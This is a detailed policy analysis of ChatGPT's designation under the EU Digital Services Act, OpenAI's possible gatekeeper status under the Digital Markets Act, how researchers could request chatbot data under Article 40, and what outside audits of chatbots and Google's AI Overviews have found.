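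| The period before October 2024 | 11.2 million |
| October 2024 to March 2025 | 41.3 million |
| April to September 2025 | 120.4 million |
| October 2025 to March 2026 | 159.1 million |
| April to September 2026 | 185.6 million |

The first two figures come from Search Engine Land and the newest from OpenAI's help page *EU Digital Services Act (DSA)*. In spring 2025, ChatGPT search had slightly fewer users than the threshold for designation. Six months later, it had more than two and a half times the required number.

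The Commission has relied on the companies' own numbers, which it publishes with a note that it may still assess how the companies calculated them. ChatGPT now has about half as many monthly users in the EU as Google Search, which is listed at 364 million, and more than Bing, which has 119 million. But monthly user counts don't measure how often each person searches. OpenAI says that ChatGPT handles about one search-like query for every five on Google, although Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Search Volume Is Now About 20% Of Google's* notes that OpenAI has not explained the comparison.

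The Commission took ten months to act on the figure of 120.4 million. Slaughter and May attribute the wait to the debate over whether a generative AI assistant could be a search engine. By February 2026, a Commission source had told Agence Europe that it was moving towards a formal designation. The Commission was still assessing the matter when OpenAI published the figure of 159.1 million in late April, according to *OpenAI user growth revives questions over classification under EU digital law* (Brandstätter, 2026). In July, the Commission signalled that it might act as soon as August, and it designated ChatGPT on 31 August.

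If the Commission had designated ChatGPT in November 2025, OpenAI's extra duties would have begun before the Hungarian election of April 2026, and researchers could at least have asked for data about the election.

OpenAI must comply within four months of being notified of the decision, "by January 2027", according to the European Commission's *Commission designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under Digital Services Act*. Some press reports give an earlier date. *ChatGPT becomes the first AI chatbot designated under the DSA* (Stanciuc, 2026) mentions the end of November, but that would be only three months after the decision, and the same article gives the deadline as four months.

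OpenAI has said little in public about its status. In April, it said it had disclosed its search figures in accordance with the rules, as PYMNTS reported. It now adds on its help page that nobody should rely on the figures for anything other than DSA compliance. Amazon and Zalando challenged their designations in court and lost at first instance. It is unclear whether OpenAI has brought a similar case.

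The Commission had still not published the text of the decision when it updated its list on 6 November. Not everyone agrees that the decision covers all of ChatGPT. Stan (2026), in *Why the EU called ChatGPT a search engine, not a platform*, argues that it covers "the part of ChatGPT that retrieves, not the part that talks".

### The other chatbots

On 6 November 2026, ChatGPT was the only chatbot on the Commission's list in its own right. The other search engines on the list were Google Search and Bing.

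| Chatbot | Position under the DSA's stricter rules |
|---|---|
| ChatGPT (OpenAI) | Designated as a search engine |
| Gemini (Google) | Not designated; AI Overviews and AI Mode fall under the designation of Google Search |
| Copilot (Microsoft) | Not designated; AI features inside Bing fall under the designation of Bing |
| Grok (xAI) | Not designated; the Commission is investigating its use on X, which is a designated platform |
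| Perplexity, Claude (Anthropic) and Le Chat, also called Vibe (Mistral) | Not designated, and not part of a designated service |

A chatbot that is not on the list may still have 45 million or more users. Its provider may not regard it as a search engine, and so may never have published a count. The ChatGPT decision makes that position harder to defend for any chatbot that searches the web. The Commission can ask a provider for its user numbers and can use other information if it doubts them.

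How the DSA applies to Gemini depends on whether it is a separate product from Google Search. If it is, as Google argued in the DMA proceedings, it needs its own user count, and Google would have to apply the extra duties to it separately once it passed 45 million users. If it is merely another way into Google Search, as the Commission held under the DMA, the search engine's existing DSA designation might already cover some of what Gemini does. The Commission does not seem to have taken a public position on this under the DSA.

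The investigation of Grok, which began on 26 January 2026, shows that the Commission can examine a chatbot without designating it. But the investigation covers Grok as part of X, so Grok's own app might have to reach 45 million users by itself before the stricter rules applied to it.

### The gatekeeper test

Designation under the DSA does not automatically bring a service under the DMA. Bing has been a very large search engine under the DSA since 2023, but Microsoft does not have to share Bing's search data under the DMA because the Commission has not listed Bing as a core platform service. ChatGPT's designation under the DSA likewise does not make OpenAI a gatekeeper under the DMA.

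If a company meets certain numerical thresholds, Article 3(2) of the DMA presumes that it is a gatekeeper, with an important gateway to users and an entrenched position. The table applies these thresholds to OpenAI, treating ChatGPT as a search engine.

| Threshold | OpenAI | Met? |
|---|---|---|
| EU turnover of at least €7.5 billion in each of the last three financial years, or a market value of at least €75 billion in the last one | Investors valued OpenAI at $500 billion in October 2025 | Yes, through market value |
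| The same service in at least three EU countries | ChatGPT is available across the EU | Yes |
| At least 45 million monthly end users in the EU in the last financial year | About 110 million in 2025, by a rough calculation | Yes |
| At least 10,000 yearly business users in the EU in the last financial year | No published figure | Almost certainly |
| Both user thresholds in each of the last three financial years | Not in 2024; yes in 2025; very probably in 2026 | Not before the end of 2027 |

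OpenAI's market value is high enough that it does not have to meet the turnover condition. It cannot yet meet that condition, because even its worldwide revenue in 2024 was below €7.5 billion.

The estimate for 2025 uses the DSA figures and assumes that OpenAI's financial year is the calendar year. January to March fall in a period that averaged 41.3 million users, April to September in one that averaged 120.4 million, and October to December in one that averaged 159.1 million. Weighting each average by its number of months in 2025 gives (3 × 41.3 + 6 × 120.4 + 3 × 159.1) ÷ 12, or about 110 million. The DMA's counting rules differ slightly, but not enough to bring the estimate below 45 million. A similar calculation for 2024 gives less than 20 million.

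A search engine can easily have enough business users to meet the DMA's threshold, because the annex to the DMA counts every EU business with a commercial or professional website in the search engine's index during the year. A bicycle shop in Ghent is therefore a business user of Google Search even if its owner has never bought an ad. OpenAI might object that some of the websites it reaches are in another company's index, but it also crawls the web itself and needs only 10,000 business users.

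For other kinds of service, the business-user threshold can determine whether a service is designated. Meta removed business users from Facebook Marketplace, and the Commission then ended the service's designation because it had fewer than 10,000 business users in 2024, according to the European Commission's *Annual report on the implementation of Regulation (EU) 2022/1925* (2026). OpenAI could hardly reduce its business users in this way without removing much of the web from its search results.

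If ChatGPT keeps its users through 2027, OpenAI will have to notify the Commission by about the end of February 2028. The Commission would then have 45 working days to designate it, and OpenAI would have six months after that to comply. Article 6(11) could therefore apply to ChatGPT from about November 2028. For Google, nearly three years will have passed between the date the article began to apply and the first data shared under the Commission's measures. If OpenAI's rivals faced a similar delay, they would wait until 2031 for such data.

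### How OpenAI could resist

A company that meets every threshold can still argue that its service is not an important gateway. Microsoft succeeded with this argument for Bing in February 2024. Two years later, the Commission accepted Apple's arguments about Apple Maps and Apple Ads. It cited the relatively low use of Apple Maps in the EU and the small scale of Apple Ads (Pingen, 2026, *Overview of the Latest DMA Developments*).

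OpenAI would find it harder to argue that its service has too few users, because ChatGPT has more users than Bing and is growing much faster. It could argue instead that businesses do not depend on ChatGPT to reach customers, because most of its searches end without a click on any website. That argument is reasonable for a newspaper that depends on website visits, but weaker for a bicycle shop, since a customer who reads the shop's name in an answer can walk there. ChatGPT also began showing ads in Europe in August 2026, which weakens the argument further by giving businesses another way to reach its users.

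### Designation below the thresholds

The Commission can act before the three years have passed by opening a market investigation. It can then designate a company that misses one or more thresholds but still fits the general description of a gatekeeper. The relevant factors include network effects, advantages from data, and how hard it is for users and businesses to switch. In November 2025, the Commission opened such investigations into the cloud services of Amazon and Microsoft, neither of which met the thresholds.

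An investigation into ChatGPT might save little time. The Commission aims to finish investigations within 12 months, so one opened in January 2027 would lead to a decision around January 2028, only a few months before the Commission could designate OpenAI under the ordinary presumption.

A legal obstacle matters more for data access than the timetable does. If the Commission finds that a company does not yet have an entrenched position but soon will, Article 17(4) allows it to impose only duties from a short list, which does not include the duty to share search data in Article 6(11). To make OpenAI share search data early, the Commission would have to show that ChatGPT's position is already entrenched and durable. That would be difficult because OpenAI launched ChatGPT's search feature only in October 2024.

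### Why the label matters

The Commission could also list ChatGPT as a virtual assistant. Some of the resulting duties would suit a chatbot well, such as letting other companies' products work with features that the assistant controls. But listing ChatGPT only as an assistant probably would not give rivals any search data, because Article 6(11) covers only search engines and Article 6(1) applies the duties to the services listed in the designation decision.

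A rival could reply that the assistant contains a search engine, so its searches should count. The Commission could reach the same result more safely by listing ChatGPT twice, as an assistant and as a search engine, because the DMA's annex treats services in different categories as distinct even when a company offers them together. Each service would have to pass the test separately.

If ChatGPT were treated as an assistant, all its EU users would count, whether or not it searched for them, so it may have passed 45 million as early as 2024. If it did, the three years could end in December 2026 instead of December 2027. However, the business users would be developers who make their software available through the assistant, and OpenAI would need 10,000 of them in the EU in each of the three years. Whether it had that many in 2024 could depend on whether people who made custom GPTs count as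 developers.

Google is already a gatekeeper, and its duty to share search data covers Gemini in principle, so rivals could eventually get Gemini's search data without a new designation. Microsoft is a gatekeeper for Windows and LinkedIn, but that does not give anyone access to search data from Bing or Copilot.

### The Commission's review of the DMA

The Commission had to review the DMA by May 2026, and AI and cloud computing were the most prominent subjects in its consultation. Many respondents wanted the law to cover chatbots more clearly. Some proposed a new category for generative AI services, while others wanted to add AI services to the definition of a search engine. A few proposals went well beyond Article 6(11), such as requiring companies to share model parameters and users' chat histories.

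The European Commission's *Review of Regulation (EU) 2022/1925* (2026) concluded in April that the DMA "does not need to be amended" at this stage. The Commission said it would further assess whether to designate some AI services as virtual assistants and would consider updating the duties that apply to AI. Kirkwood (2026), in *What the EU's First Digital Markets Act Review Actually Changes*, describes the outcome as a decision to enforce the existing law rather than expand it.

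In the accompanying staff document, the European Commission wrote that no company had notified it of a virtual assistant that met the thresholds. It also left open the possibility of a market investigation into whether AI services should become a new type of core platform service. This would be the slowest option, because adding a category requires a change to the law, which the Commission would have to propose and the European Parliament and national governments would then negotiate.

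The International Center for Law & Economics (ICLE) correctly pointed out that a company cannot become a gatekeeper for an AI service unless the service fits an existing category. This requirement has become less of an obstacle since the review. In April, the Commission had not yet decided that chatbots with search functions could be search engines under either law. Its July and August decisions make the search engine category look like the most direct route to ChatGPT's data, although the review concentrated on assistants. Vermeulen and Lemoine wrote after the August decision that a gatekeeper designation "no longer looks far-fetched" if OpenAI meets the thresholds.

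### Should ChatGPT become a gatekeeper's service?

The case for designation rests on the same cycle that led the EU to regulate Google. A chatbot with many users receives more questions, from which its provider can learn which sources help, and this may attract still more users. The Commission's staff document finds economies of scale, network effects and vertical integration at several levels of the AI industry. Another argument is that the current situation is unfair, because OpenAI can apply for Google's search data under Article 6(11), while a small search engine that competes with both companies gets no data from OpenAI.

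Gatekeepers and groups affiliated with them told the Commission that competition in AI is strong and that intervention would be premature. Both claims serve their interests, but the first is hard to dismiss. ChatGPT is one of the few services that has taken a noticeable share of searches from Google, and several well-funded companies are trying to take users from ChatGPT. If a duty to share data burdened ChatGPT, Google's strongest challenger, it could protect Google. The DMA's three-year condition exists partly to avoid treating a sudden success as a lasting one.

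ChatGPT's data could show rivals how people pursue a subject through several questions, which Google's dataset hardly does. But whole conversations would be much harder to anonymise than single searches. If OpenAI had to split conversations into single questions to protect its users, the data would lose most of its value to rivals.

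## What data researchers could ask a chatbot provider for

From January 2027, the university lab in Leuven can request data about ChatGPT under Article 40 of the DSA. OpenAI has not yet had to publish a data catalogue, so the lab has to work out which records ChatGPT is likely to produce. The four types of search data are a good place to start.

### From search records to chatbot records

When the woman in Ghent typed "bike repair open sunday" into Google, she produced query, view, ranking and click data. If she tells ChatGPT that her chain has snapped and asks who can fix it today, she produces a rough equivalent of each type.

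| Search data | Closest records in a chatbot | Where the match fails |
|---|---|---|
| Query | Her message, and the search queries the model writes from it | One message can lead to several queries or none, and earlier messages can change its meaning |
| View | The pages the system retrieves, the sources it cites and the answer she reads | The model uses pages she never sees, and she reads sentences that are on no website |
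| Ranking | The order of the retrieved pages, and the place of each source in the answer | A source can shape the whole answer but appear only once, at the end |
| Click | The links she opens | She may act on the answer without opening a link, and her next message may reveal more than a click |

A researcher who requests "queries" should ask for both the users' messages and the search queries the model writes. For example, if a user asks, "Why do they want to cut my pension?", the model might search for "pension reform criticism", which will probably find more hostile articles than "pension reform" would. The researcher needs both the message and the query to see how the model turned the question into that search.

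The difference between retrieved and cited pages also matters. In a hypothetical case, the system retrieves twelve pages, passes five to the model and cites three. An outsider sees only the three cited pages. If a public broadcaster is not among them, the outsider cannot tell whether the search missed it, the broadcaster had blocked OpenAI's crawler, or the model received its article but did not use it.

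Some chatbot answers cite no sources. Mast (2026) points out in *Neue EU-Regulierung für ChatGPT wirft Fragen auf* that chatbots give a source and a link for far from all the information they process. Lorente and Gardhouse explain that when ChatGPT answers from its training alone, nobody can trace the answer to particular sources. OpenAI therefore probably has no record of which newspaper a sentence came from. Researchers could still ask how often ChatGPT answers political questions from its training alone.

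ChatGPT can use what it has stored about a person from earlier conversations, and Olaizola Rosenblat (2026), in *ChatGPT, Roblox Face Tough EU Rules. Implementation Is the Hard Part*, argues that this should count as profiling. Even with memory off, a user may reveal their job, health or political leanings during a conversation, and later answers will reflect that. Two people can therefore ask the same question and get different sources, and researchers cannot tell why from the question and answer alone. They need at least a marker showing whether memory or earlier messages affected the answer.

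Click data are worth requesting even though most ChatGPT searches end without a click. Lorente and Gardhouse cite an estimate that ChatGPT sent people to news websites 25 million times between January and May 2025, up from 1 million a year earlier.

### How far the duty reaches beyond search

Article 40(4) gives researchers access to data for studying the systemic risks in Article 34(1), so the scope of Article 34(1) largely determines what they can request. Article 34(1) requires a provider to assess risks from its service "and its related systems", including algorithmic systems, and from how people use the service. Vermeulen and Lemoine see a case for treating ChatGPT's chat function as one of these related systems. If they are right, OpenAI has to assess the risks of conversations in which ChatGPT never searches, and researchers can request data about them.

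The full press release on the designation slightly supports this argument. In it, the European Commission said it would gain powers to investigate the functionalities behind the services "and, where applicable, any related system". But the same sentence also covers Reddit and Roblox, and it concerns the Commission's own powers. The Commission has not publicly identified ChatGPT's conversations as a related system.

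Stan, drawing on reporting by Politico, illustrates the narrower view with a user who asks ChatGPT to name the candidates in a local election. The DSA should apply to that request, but it may not apply if the user goes on to discuss whom to vote for and misinformation comes up. The legal scholar Joan Barata would draw the line even closer to conventional search. Before the designation, in Tech Policy Press' *EU weighs regulating OpenAI's ChatGPT under the DSA*, he distinguished tools that only assist with searching from the delivery of elaborate answers, even when those began with a search.

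OpenAI's documents support both sides. Its *2025 EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report Cover Letter* lists "ChatGPT Search" and "ChatGPT" as separate services, which supports the narrower view. But OpenAI reports on both under the DSA's general rules, so it seems to accept that the law applies to the chat interface in some way. OpenAI also describes ChatGPT Search as a service that "may decide to search based on what you ask". On that description, the decision whether to search is part of the search service, and an answer ChatGPT gives without searching is one result of that decision.

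The comparison with Snapchat, which the Commission designated for its social network, does not settle which duties cover a product's other functions. *5 Things to Know About the Digital Services Act 2026 Risk Reports* (Scott and Jahangir, 2026) says that Snapchat's 2026 risk report added the recruitment of children into crime. Snap probably could not assess that risk properly while ignoring private messages. But a duty to consider how messages contribute to a risk does not give researchers a right to read them.

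ChatGPT's functions are also more closely connected than Snapchat's, because ChatGPT search needs the language model to write the queries and the answer, while a social network can work without private messages. The case for access therefore probably depends on how a particular conversation relates to search.

| Type of record | Connection with search | Case for access |
|---|---|---|
| An answer based on retrieved pages | Product of the search function | Strong |
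| Memory or earlier messages that shaped a search | Input to the search | Fairly strong |
| A factual question answered without a search | Result of the decision not to search | Reasonable, but untested |
| Emotional support or role play without a search | Same product and same model | Weak, unless the whole chat function is a related system |

This would leave out some of the conversations that worry people most. Researchers studying teenagers who rely on ChatGPT for company would need the broad version of the argument, even though the DSA's systemic risks include harm to minors and to mental well-being.

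### What is public in a private conversation

Article 40(12) covers data that are publicly accessible in a service's interface, but most of what ChatGPT writes is visible to only one person.

Users can share a conversation through a link that anyone who has it can open. Researchers can collect links that people have posted on websites or social networks. They probably could not make OpenAI hand over a list of all shared links, because a conversation sent to one friend is hardly public in the way a post on X is. Posted links would also be a poor sample of conversations, since people tend to share answers that are funny, impressive or badly wrong.

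OpenAI's catalogue of custom GPTs is more clearly public. It has a section of GPTs selected by OpenAI and a leaderboard of popular ones. Researchers could use it to find, for example, GPTs that claim to give voting advice, but not to see what people ask those GPTs.

The answers to the lab's own test prompts will usually be the most useful data. The lab can probably collect them in bulk under Article 40(12), as it can with Google's results pages. It would do best to use new accounts on the free version, because many voters will use that version and a new account has no memory of earlier conversations. OpenAI's developer interface would be more convenient, but its answers may differ from those in the app.

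A chatbot provider might try to use its terms of service against researchers who send thousands of prompts automatically. *Terms of (Ab)Use* (2026) examined the terms of six chatbots, including ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. All six restrict what users may enter and what they may do with the output, and forbid reverse engineering, with some exceptions. The Commission's objection to X's ban on scraping should protect test prompts too, but its decision on X does not bind OpenAI.

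From January 2027, Article 39 requires OpenAI to publish a searchable repository of the ads in ChatGPT, open to everyone. It must include the main parameters used to target ads at particular groups of people. OpenAI began showing ads in ChatGPT in 31 European markets on 24 August 2026. They appear as sponsored cards below the answers on the free and cheapest paid versions, and OpenAI matches them to the topic of the conversation.

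Advertisers on ChatGPT give OpenAI "context hints", which describe the conversations, topics or keywords where their products may be relevant. Olaizola Rosenblat wants OpenAI to publish the hints for each ad, so that anyone can check whether a company asked to appear beside conversations about, for example, symptoms of an illness. OpenAI could plausibly argue that the wording of Article 39 does not cover the hints, because they describe conversations and not groups of people. But someone who describes symptoms to a chatbot probably has them, so targeting the conversation comes close to targeting the person. Olaizola Rosenblat suggests that the Commission settle the question in guidelines.

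### What companies disclose already

The yearly risk reports contain some information about AI features. In 2025, most designated companies rated AI as an emerging threat. By 2026, according to Scott and Jahangir, they were considering generative AI across all types of harm. Google, for example, added risks related to unhealthy relationships with chatbots and to people using AI when they are thinking about suicide or self-harm.

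These reports can help with an application, because a provider's data catalogue should include data on the risks it has identified. If Google names unhealthy relationships with chatbots as a risk, it will be harder for the company to say it has no relevant data to share. But companies choose how to describe their own risks. X acknowledged that AI makes fake intimate images cheaper to produce but wrote mostly about images made elsewhere. At the time, the Commission was investigating images made with X's own chatbot, Grok.

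OpenAI must complete its first risk assessment by January 2027, when its new duties begin, but the public may not see it for more than a year because publication is tied to the first audit. The first group of designated companies published theirs about 15 months after their duties began. On that schedule, the ChatGPT assessment would come out in spring 2028.

OpenAI also runs its own programmes for researchers. In June 2026, it invited proposals for an Economic Research Exchange, which gives each selected project $25,000, $7,500 a month for an assistant, and access to approved usage data under a confidentiality agreement (OpenAI, 2026). Researchers design and analyse their own studies but must coordinate publication with OpenAI. The programme covers economic questions, such as how AI affects hiring and small businesses. An economist could get useful data this way, possibly much faster than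 under Article 40. A research lab could not count on this programme for a study of elections that might embarrass OpenAI.

*OpenAI Signals v3.0* (Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues, 2026) provides figures that anyone can download on how people use ChatGPT, including where users live and whether they use it for work. A separate programme offers 100,000 academics free use of OpenAI's best models for a year, according to Axios' *OpenAI offers 100,000 academics free ChatGPT access* (2026). It is meant for scientific and mathematical work and gives academics access to the product rather than to data about other users. OpenAI does not appear to have announced a programme for Article 40 yet.

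### A request about election news

Suppose the lab wants to know how ChatGPT chooses news sources before the French presidential election in spring 2027. It applies in mid-January, as soon as OpenAI's duties begin. If Coimisiún na Meán takes the full 80 working days, it will decide in May, after the election, so the lab's results could at best help with later campaigns.

The application form for OpenAI's *Economic Research Exchange* is a useful guide to how specific the lab should be. Applicants are asked to state how detailed the data must be, the unit of analysis, whether they will link the data to other datasets and how the design protects privacy. An Article 40(4) request should include the same information.

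| Part of the request | What the lab asks for |
|---|---|
| Risks | Harm to electoral processes and to media pluralism |
| Questions | Which news sources does ChatGPT use for questions about the election? Do publishers that supply content directly to OpenAI appear more often? Do OpenAI's own election measures change the sources? |
| Unit | One record per message about the election from a user in France, without a user identifier |
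| Sample | Each day, 2,000 random messages that led to a web search and 2,000 that did not |
| Period | The eight weeks before the second round of voting |
| Variables for every message | Date; language; topic, from a list the lab supplies; whether ChatGPT searched, and whether the user or the system started the search; whether memory or earlier messages affected the answer; version of the system |
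| Further variables for searches | Queries written by the model; websites retrieved, in order; websites passed to the model; websites cited; links clicked; whether the publisher supplies content to OpenAI |
| Other material | Results of existing tests in which OpenAI changed how ChatGPT selects sources; a codebook and a changelog |
| Access | Four named researchers for 12 months, in a secure processing environment; only totals based on at least 50 messages may leave it |

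The question about publishers has a factual basis, since OpenAI says that ChatGPT search draws partly on "content provided directly by" its partners. If those partners appear more often, it may simply be because their articles are better or easier to retrieve. The lab could compare how often ChatGPT cites partners and other publishers when it has retrieved pages from both, though existing A/B tests would be better evidence than this comparison.

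The sample would contain 112,000 messages that led to a search, or 2,000 a day. The lab could estimate the daily share of answers that cite a particular newspaper to within about 1.3 percentage points, if the true share is 10%. It could therefore notice a sudden change after a debate or a software update. The daily samples would be too small to follow a small local newspaper, so the lab would have to combine several weeks of data.

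The lab also has to explain why public data would not be enough. Its test prompts can show which sources ChatGPT cites, but not which pages it retrieved and left out, or what voters asked. What voters asked matters a great deal for judging a risk. Suppose ChatGPT cites an unreliable website in 30% of answers to one question and 2% of answers to another. If 1,000 people ask the first question and a million ask the second, the first produces 300 such answers and the second 20,000. Mast similarly says of risk assessments that developers test chatbots under laboratory conditions, but someone should also look at how people in the EU use them.

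### How OpenAI might object

OpenAI's first objection would probably be privacy. It told economists that it would not share conversation data "under any circumstances", but that rule was for a voluntary programme and cannot bind a Digital Services Coordinator. A provider can ask for changes on only two grounds, and privacy as such is not one of them, although OpenAI could argue that its users' conversations are confidential information.

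The concern is still serious, because a conversation keeps one person's messages together and in order, which is what made the AOL search logs so revealing. Messages about an election can also reveal political opinions, for which the GDPR has stricter rules. The lab therefore does not request the text of messages or answers. Of the variables it does request, the search queries are the riskiest, because the model may have copied personal details into them. OpenAI could delete queries that contain names other than those of candidates and parties, and the researchers would see the rest only inside the secure environment.

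*Grounding AI Policy* (2024), by CDT, a digital rights organisation in Washington, suggests closed systems of this kind and differential privacy for sharing chat logs. Differential privacy adds small random errors to published totals so that nobody can tell whether a particular person's data are included. An error of ten hardly matters if ChatGPT cited a newspaper 8,000 times, but it could badly distort the figure for a website cited 60 times.

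These precautions would not work for every study. Researchers who want to know whether ChatGPT changes a voter's mind over a long conversation have to read the conversation. A coordinator might well refuse to let them do so without the user's consent. Asking volunteers to donate their conversations would be easier to defend.

OpenAI could also say that the lists of retrieved pages reveal how its search system works, and that its arrangements with publishers are trade secrets. It would then have to propose an alternative, such as data on groups of publishers instead of individual names. The lab could still compare partners with other publishers, but it could not find out whether the answers had used a particular propaganda website. OpenAI would have a stronger objection if the lab asked why an outside search company had ranked the pages as it did, because OpenAI has the list it received but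 may not know the reasons for the ranking.

The hardest objection to answer may be that the data no longer exist. OpenAI might store a conversation but discard the list of pages that ChatGPT retrieved and never cited. Olaizola Rosenblat describes the same problem with Roblox, where much of the voice chat and behaviour that researchers would want to study is not stored for long. Article 40 does not require providers to keep data in case a researcher wants them later. The Commission can order a company to retain documents, but only to check its compliance with the DSA.

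OpenAI would still have to offer other data for the same purpose. It could rerun the old queries, but the results would be different months later. The lab would do better to request data from a future period as well, such as the weeks before the next national election, so that OpenAI receives the reasoned request before it deletes anything. OpenAI might reply, as Meta has argued, that it does not have to create new data. But the list of retrieved pages exists at least briefly, and saving it is not quite the same as creating it. The rules do not settle which view is right.

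Finally, OpenAI might refuse to provide the messages that did not lead to a search, because it considers them outside the designated search engine. That is not one of the two grounds for changing a request, so OpenAI would probably have to challenge the request in court. The lab should therefore make the two halves of its sample separate parts of the request, so that if a court suspended access to one half, the lab could still begin work on the other.

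## What audits of chatbots have found without internal data

Independent evidence about chatbots still comes mainly from outside audits. In 2023, the European non-profits AlgorithmWatch and AI Forensics carried out an early audit of Microsoft's Bing Chat (now Copilot). They asked it about elections in Switzerland and two German states, and found factual errors in its answers. Researchers have since tested more services in more languages, and some have recorded what real users do.

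These audits can show that a service makes a certain kind of mistake, which services make it more often, and whether a company's public claims are accurate. They are much worse at showing how many people see a mistake.

### Scripted prompts

In the simplest design, researchers write or collect a list of questions, enter them into the public product and save the answers. For *Measuring Google AI Overviews*, Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery (2026) used a program to type 55,393 trending queries into Google from a server in Virginia over 40 days in March and April 2026, with a fresh browser for each query. Google showed an AI Overview for 13.7% of all queries, 64.7% of those phrased as questions and 7.5% of political ones.

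The researchers split the overviews into 98,020 claims and had a language model compare each claim with the pages that the overview cited. The cited pages did not support 11.0% of the claims. In most of these cases, no cited page mentioned the claim, but cited pages contradicted 2.7% of all claims. Two human reviewers checked 100 of the model's verdicts and agreed with 98.

The true figure could be lower, because the researchers did not collect social media and video pages. If those pages supported every claim they could have, the figure would fall to about 5.3%. Neither figure is an error rate, since a claim can match its source and still be false.

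Google says that AI Overviews draw on "top web results", but 29.8% of the cited domains did not appear on the first page of results for the same query. The cited sites scored better for credibility than the first page as a whole, but slightly worse than its top three links. The comparison with ordinary search therefore depends on how far down the page people read.

Studies also reach different results on whether AI search relies on too few sources, depending on which sources they count. Interface's *From Crisis to Renewal* (2026) describes a test of four AI tools by the British think tank IPPR, in which the most cited news outlet received 34% of all citations of journalism. The test used only 100 queries, each entered once. Xu and colleagues found that the five most cited websites received 20% of citations in AI Overviews, compared with 47% of the links on the first page. IPPR counted only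 news outlets, while Xu and colleagues counted every website, so both results can hold if an AI tool cites a wide range of websites but relies heavily on one news outlet for journalism.

The Dutch data protection authority, Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, used a similar design before the national election of October 2025. It compared four chatbots with two established online tools that match voters with parties (*AP warns*, 2025). The chatbots put either the far-right PVV or the left-wing GroenLinks-PvdA first in more than 56% of cases, and one chatbot did so in over 80%. Some other parties hardly appeared even when the voter's positions matched theirs perfectly, according to the Dutch research programme AlgoSoc. Scripted prompts work well for this question because researchers who invent a voter know which party the chatbot should recommend.

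The design's weakness is that the researchers choose the questions. Xu and colleagues used popular queries, but about half concerned sport and only 278 concerned health. They also used fresh browsers with no search history, so the study cannot show what results Google gives someone who has used it for ten years.

### Developer interfaces

In *Chatbots and the Ballot Box*, de la Fuente, Read and Benzoni (2026) tested six models in June 2026 for the Institute for Strategic Dialogue (ISD), a non-profit that studies disinformation. For each of ten American states, they wrote 15 ordinary questions about voting and five leading questions based on false or disputed claims. They put each question to each model once in English and once in Spanish, which produced 2,400 answers. Sending prompts through a developer interface is faster than using an app, but only five of the models had a suitable interface,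 so the researchers had to type the prompts for the sixth, Meta's, by hand.

Of the answers to ordinary questions in English, 71% were accurate and complete, 16% were incomplete, and 12% were outdated or wrong. Meta's model twice gave the wrong date for election day. In Spanish, only 55% of the answers were accurate and complete. The models did better on the leading questions, and none endorsed the false claim more than 4% of the time.

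ISD treats the 12% as the answers that could seriously mislead a voter. That figure may be too low because it excludes incomplete answers, which ISD's own grading rules define as those that could cause a voter to miss a deadline or have a ballot rejected.

OpenAI's GPT-5.5 did best in English, with 89% accurate and complete answers, followed by Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash with 84%. Each model answered only 150 questions in English, so a five-point gap could easily be chance. Anthropic's Sonnet 4.6 scored 64%, and its gap with GPT-5.5 is too large for chance to be a likely explanation. The researchers asked each question only once, so the results cannot show how reliably a model answers any particular question.

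De la Fuente and colleagues acknowledge that companies may add instructions, filters and election safeguards to their apps that the developer interface lacks. The app's answers could be better than the test suggests, for example if it sends voters to an official website, or worse if its extra instructions make answers shorter and less complete. ISD did not measure the difference, but researchers could do so by sending the same few hundred prompts through both the app and the developer interface on the same day.

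### Panels of real users

Panels show what people do after they read an answer. In *Investigating Click Behaviors On Google Search Result Pages*, Chapekis, Lieb and colleagues (2026) used March 2025 browsing records from 900 American adults who had agreed to let the Pew Research Center track them. Of their 68,879 different Google searches, 18% produced an AI Overview. They clicked on an ordinary result in 8% of visits to pages with an overview and 15% of visits to pages without one. They clicked on a source cited in the overview in only about 1% of visits.

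The difference remained when the researchers allowed for the length and wording of the query and for individual habits. But Google decides which searches get an overview, so the study cannot prove that the overviews caused the difference. The researchers also did not see the pages their panel had seen, so they repeated the searches in April and used those results. Pew Research Center's *Google users are less likely to click on links* (2025) notes that the summary for a given search may change over time.

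Agarwal and Sen (2026), in *Google AI Overviews and Publisher Traffic*, avoided both problems with an experiment. In early 2026, 1,065 Americans installed a browser extension for up to two weeks. The extension hid AI Overviews from a randomly chosen group and left the page unchanged for another. (It sent a third group to Google's AI Mode, but many of them dropped out or found ways around it.)

When Google produced an overview, people who could see it made an average of 0.38 clicks on ordinary results per search. People whose extension hid it made 0.61, so the overviews reduced clicks by 38%. In a later summary, Agarwal and Sen put the reduction at 39.8%. When Google produced no overview, the two groups clicked about equally often, which suggests the groups were comparable. People without overviews were just as satisfied with their searches.

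Two academics ran this experiment without Google's data, and it is close to the A/B test that would best answer AlgorithmWatch's question to Google. It does not fully replace the request, because the participants were all American, used Chrome on a computer and came from a website for paid survey-takers. Europeans on their phones might behave differently.

Public traffic figures also provide indirect evidence. *Impact of AI Search Summaries on Website Traffic* (Khosravi and Yoganarasimhan, 2026) compared traffic to English Wikipedia articles with traffic to the same articles in other languages when Google introduced AI Overviews in the United States. According to Xu and colleagues, the overviews reduced traffic to the English articles by about 15%. This evidence is weaker than the experiment because other events at the time could have affected the English articles differently.

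All three studies indicate that AI Overviews reduce visits to websites, and the experiment is strong evidence that they are a cause. The studies disagree much more about how often people click. Pew's 15% and Agarwal and Sen's 0.61 clicks per search are far apart, even though the second figure can include several clicks from one search. Pew probably missed some clicks, because it recognised a click only if the next page matched a link it had collected weeks later. A commercial estimate in UCLA Anderson Review suggests that about a third of US Google searches in early 2026 led to a click on a public website. Google could determine the click rate from its own logs.

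Panels also show how unrepresentative scripted queries can be. Agarwal and Sen's participants got an AI Overview for about 42% of their searches in January and February 2026. That was three times the share Xu and colleagues got from trending queries a few weeks later, probably because real people ask more of the questions that trigger overviews.

The greatest weakness of panels is their small size. If one search in 5,000 were about how to vote, Pew's 68,879 searches would include about 14 such searches, far too few to study election errors. People who agree to be tracked may also avoid searching for embarrassing or sensitive things, and they would have even more reason to hold back with a chatbot.

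### Expert grading

Automated checks can compare a claim with a web page, but they may miss answers that mislead by omission. The European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an alliance of public broadcasters, and the BBC therefore asked journalists to grade answers about the news. For the EBU's *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), 22 broadcasters in 18 countries, working in 14 languages, put the same 30 questions to the free versions of ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity in May and June 2025. One question was "Why did Justin Trudeau resign?" 271 journalists graded 2,709 answers without being told which assistant had produced them.

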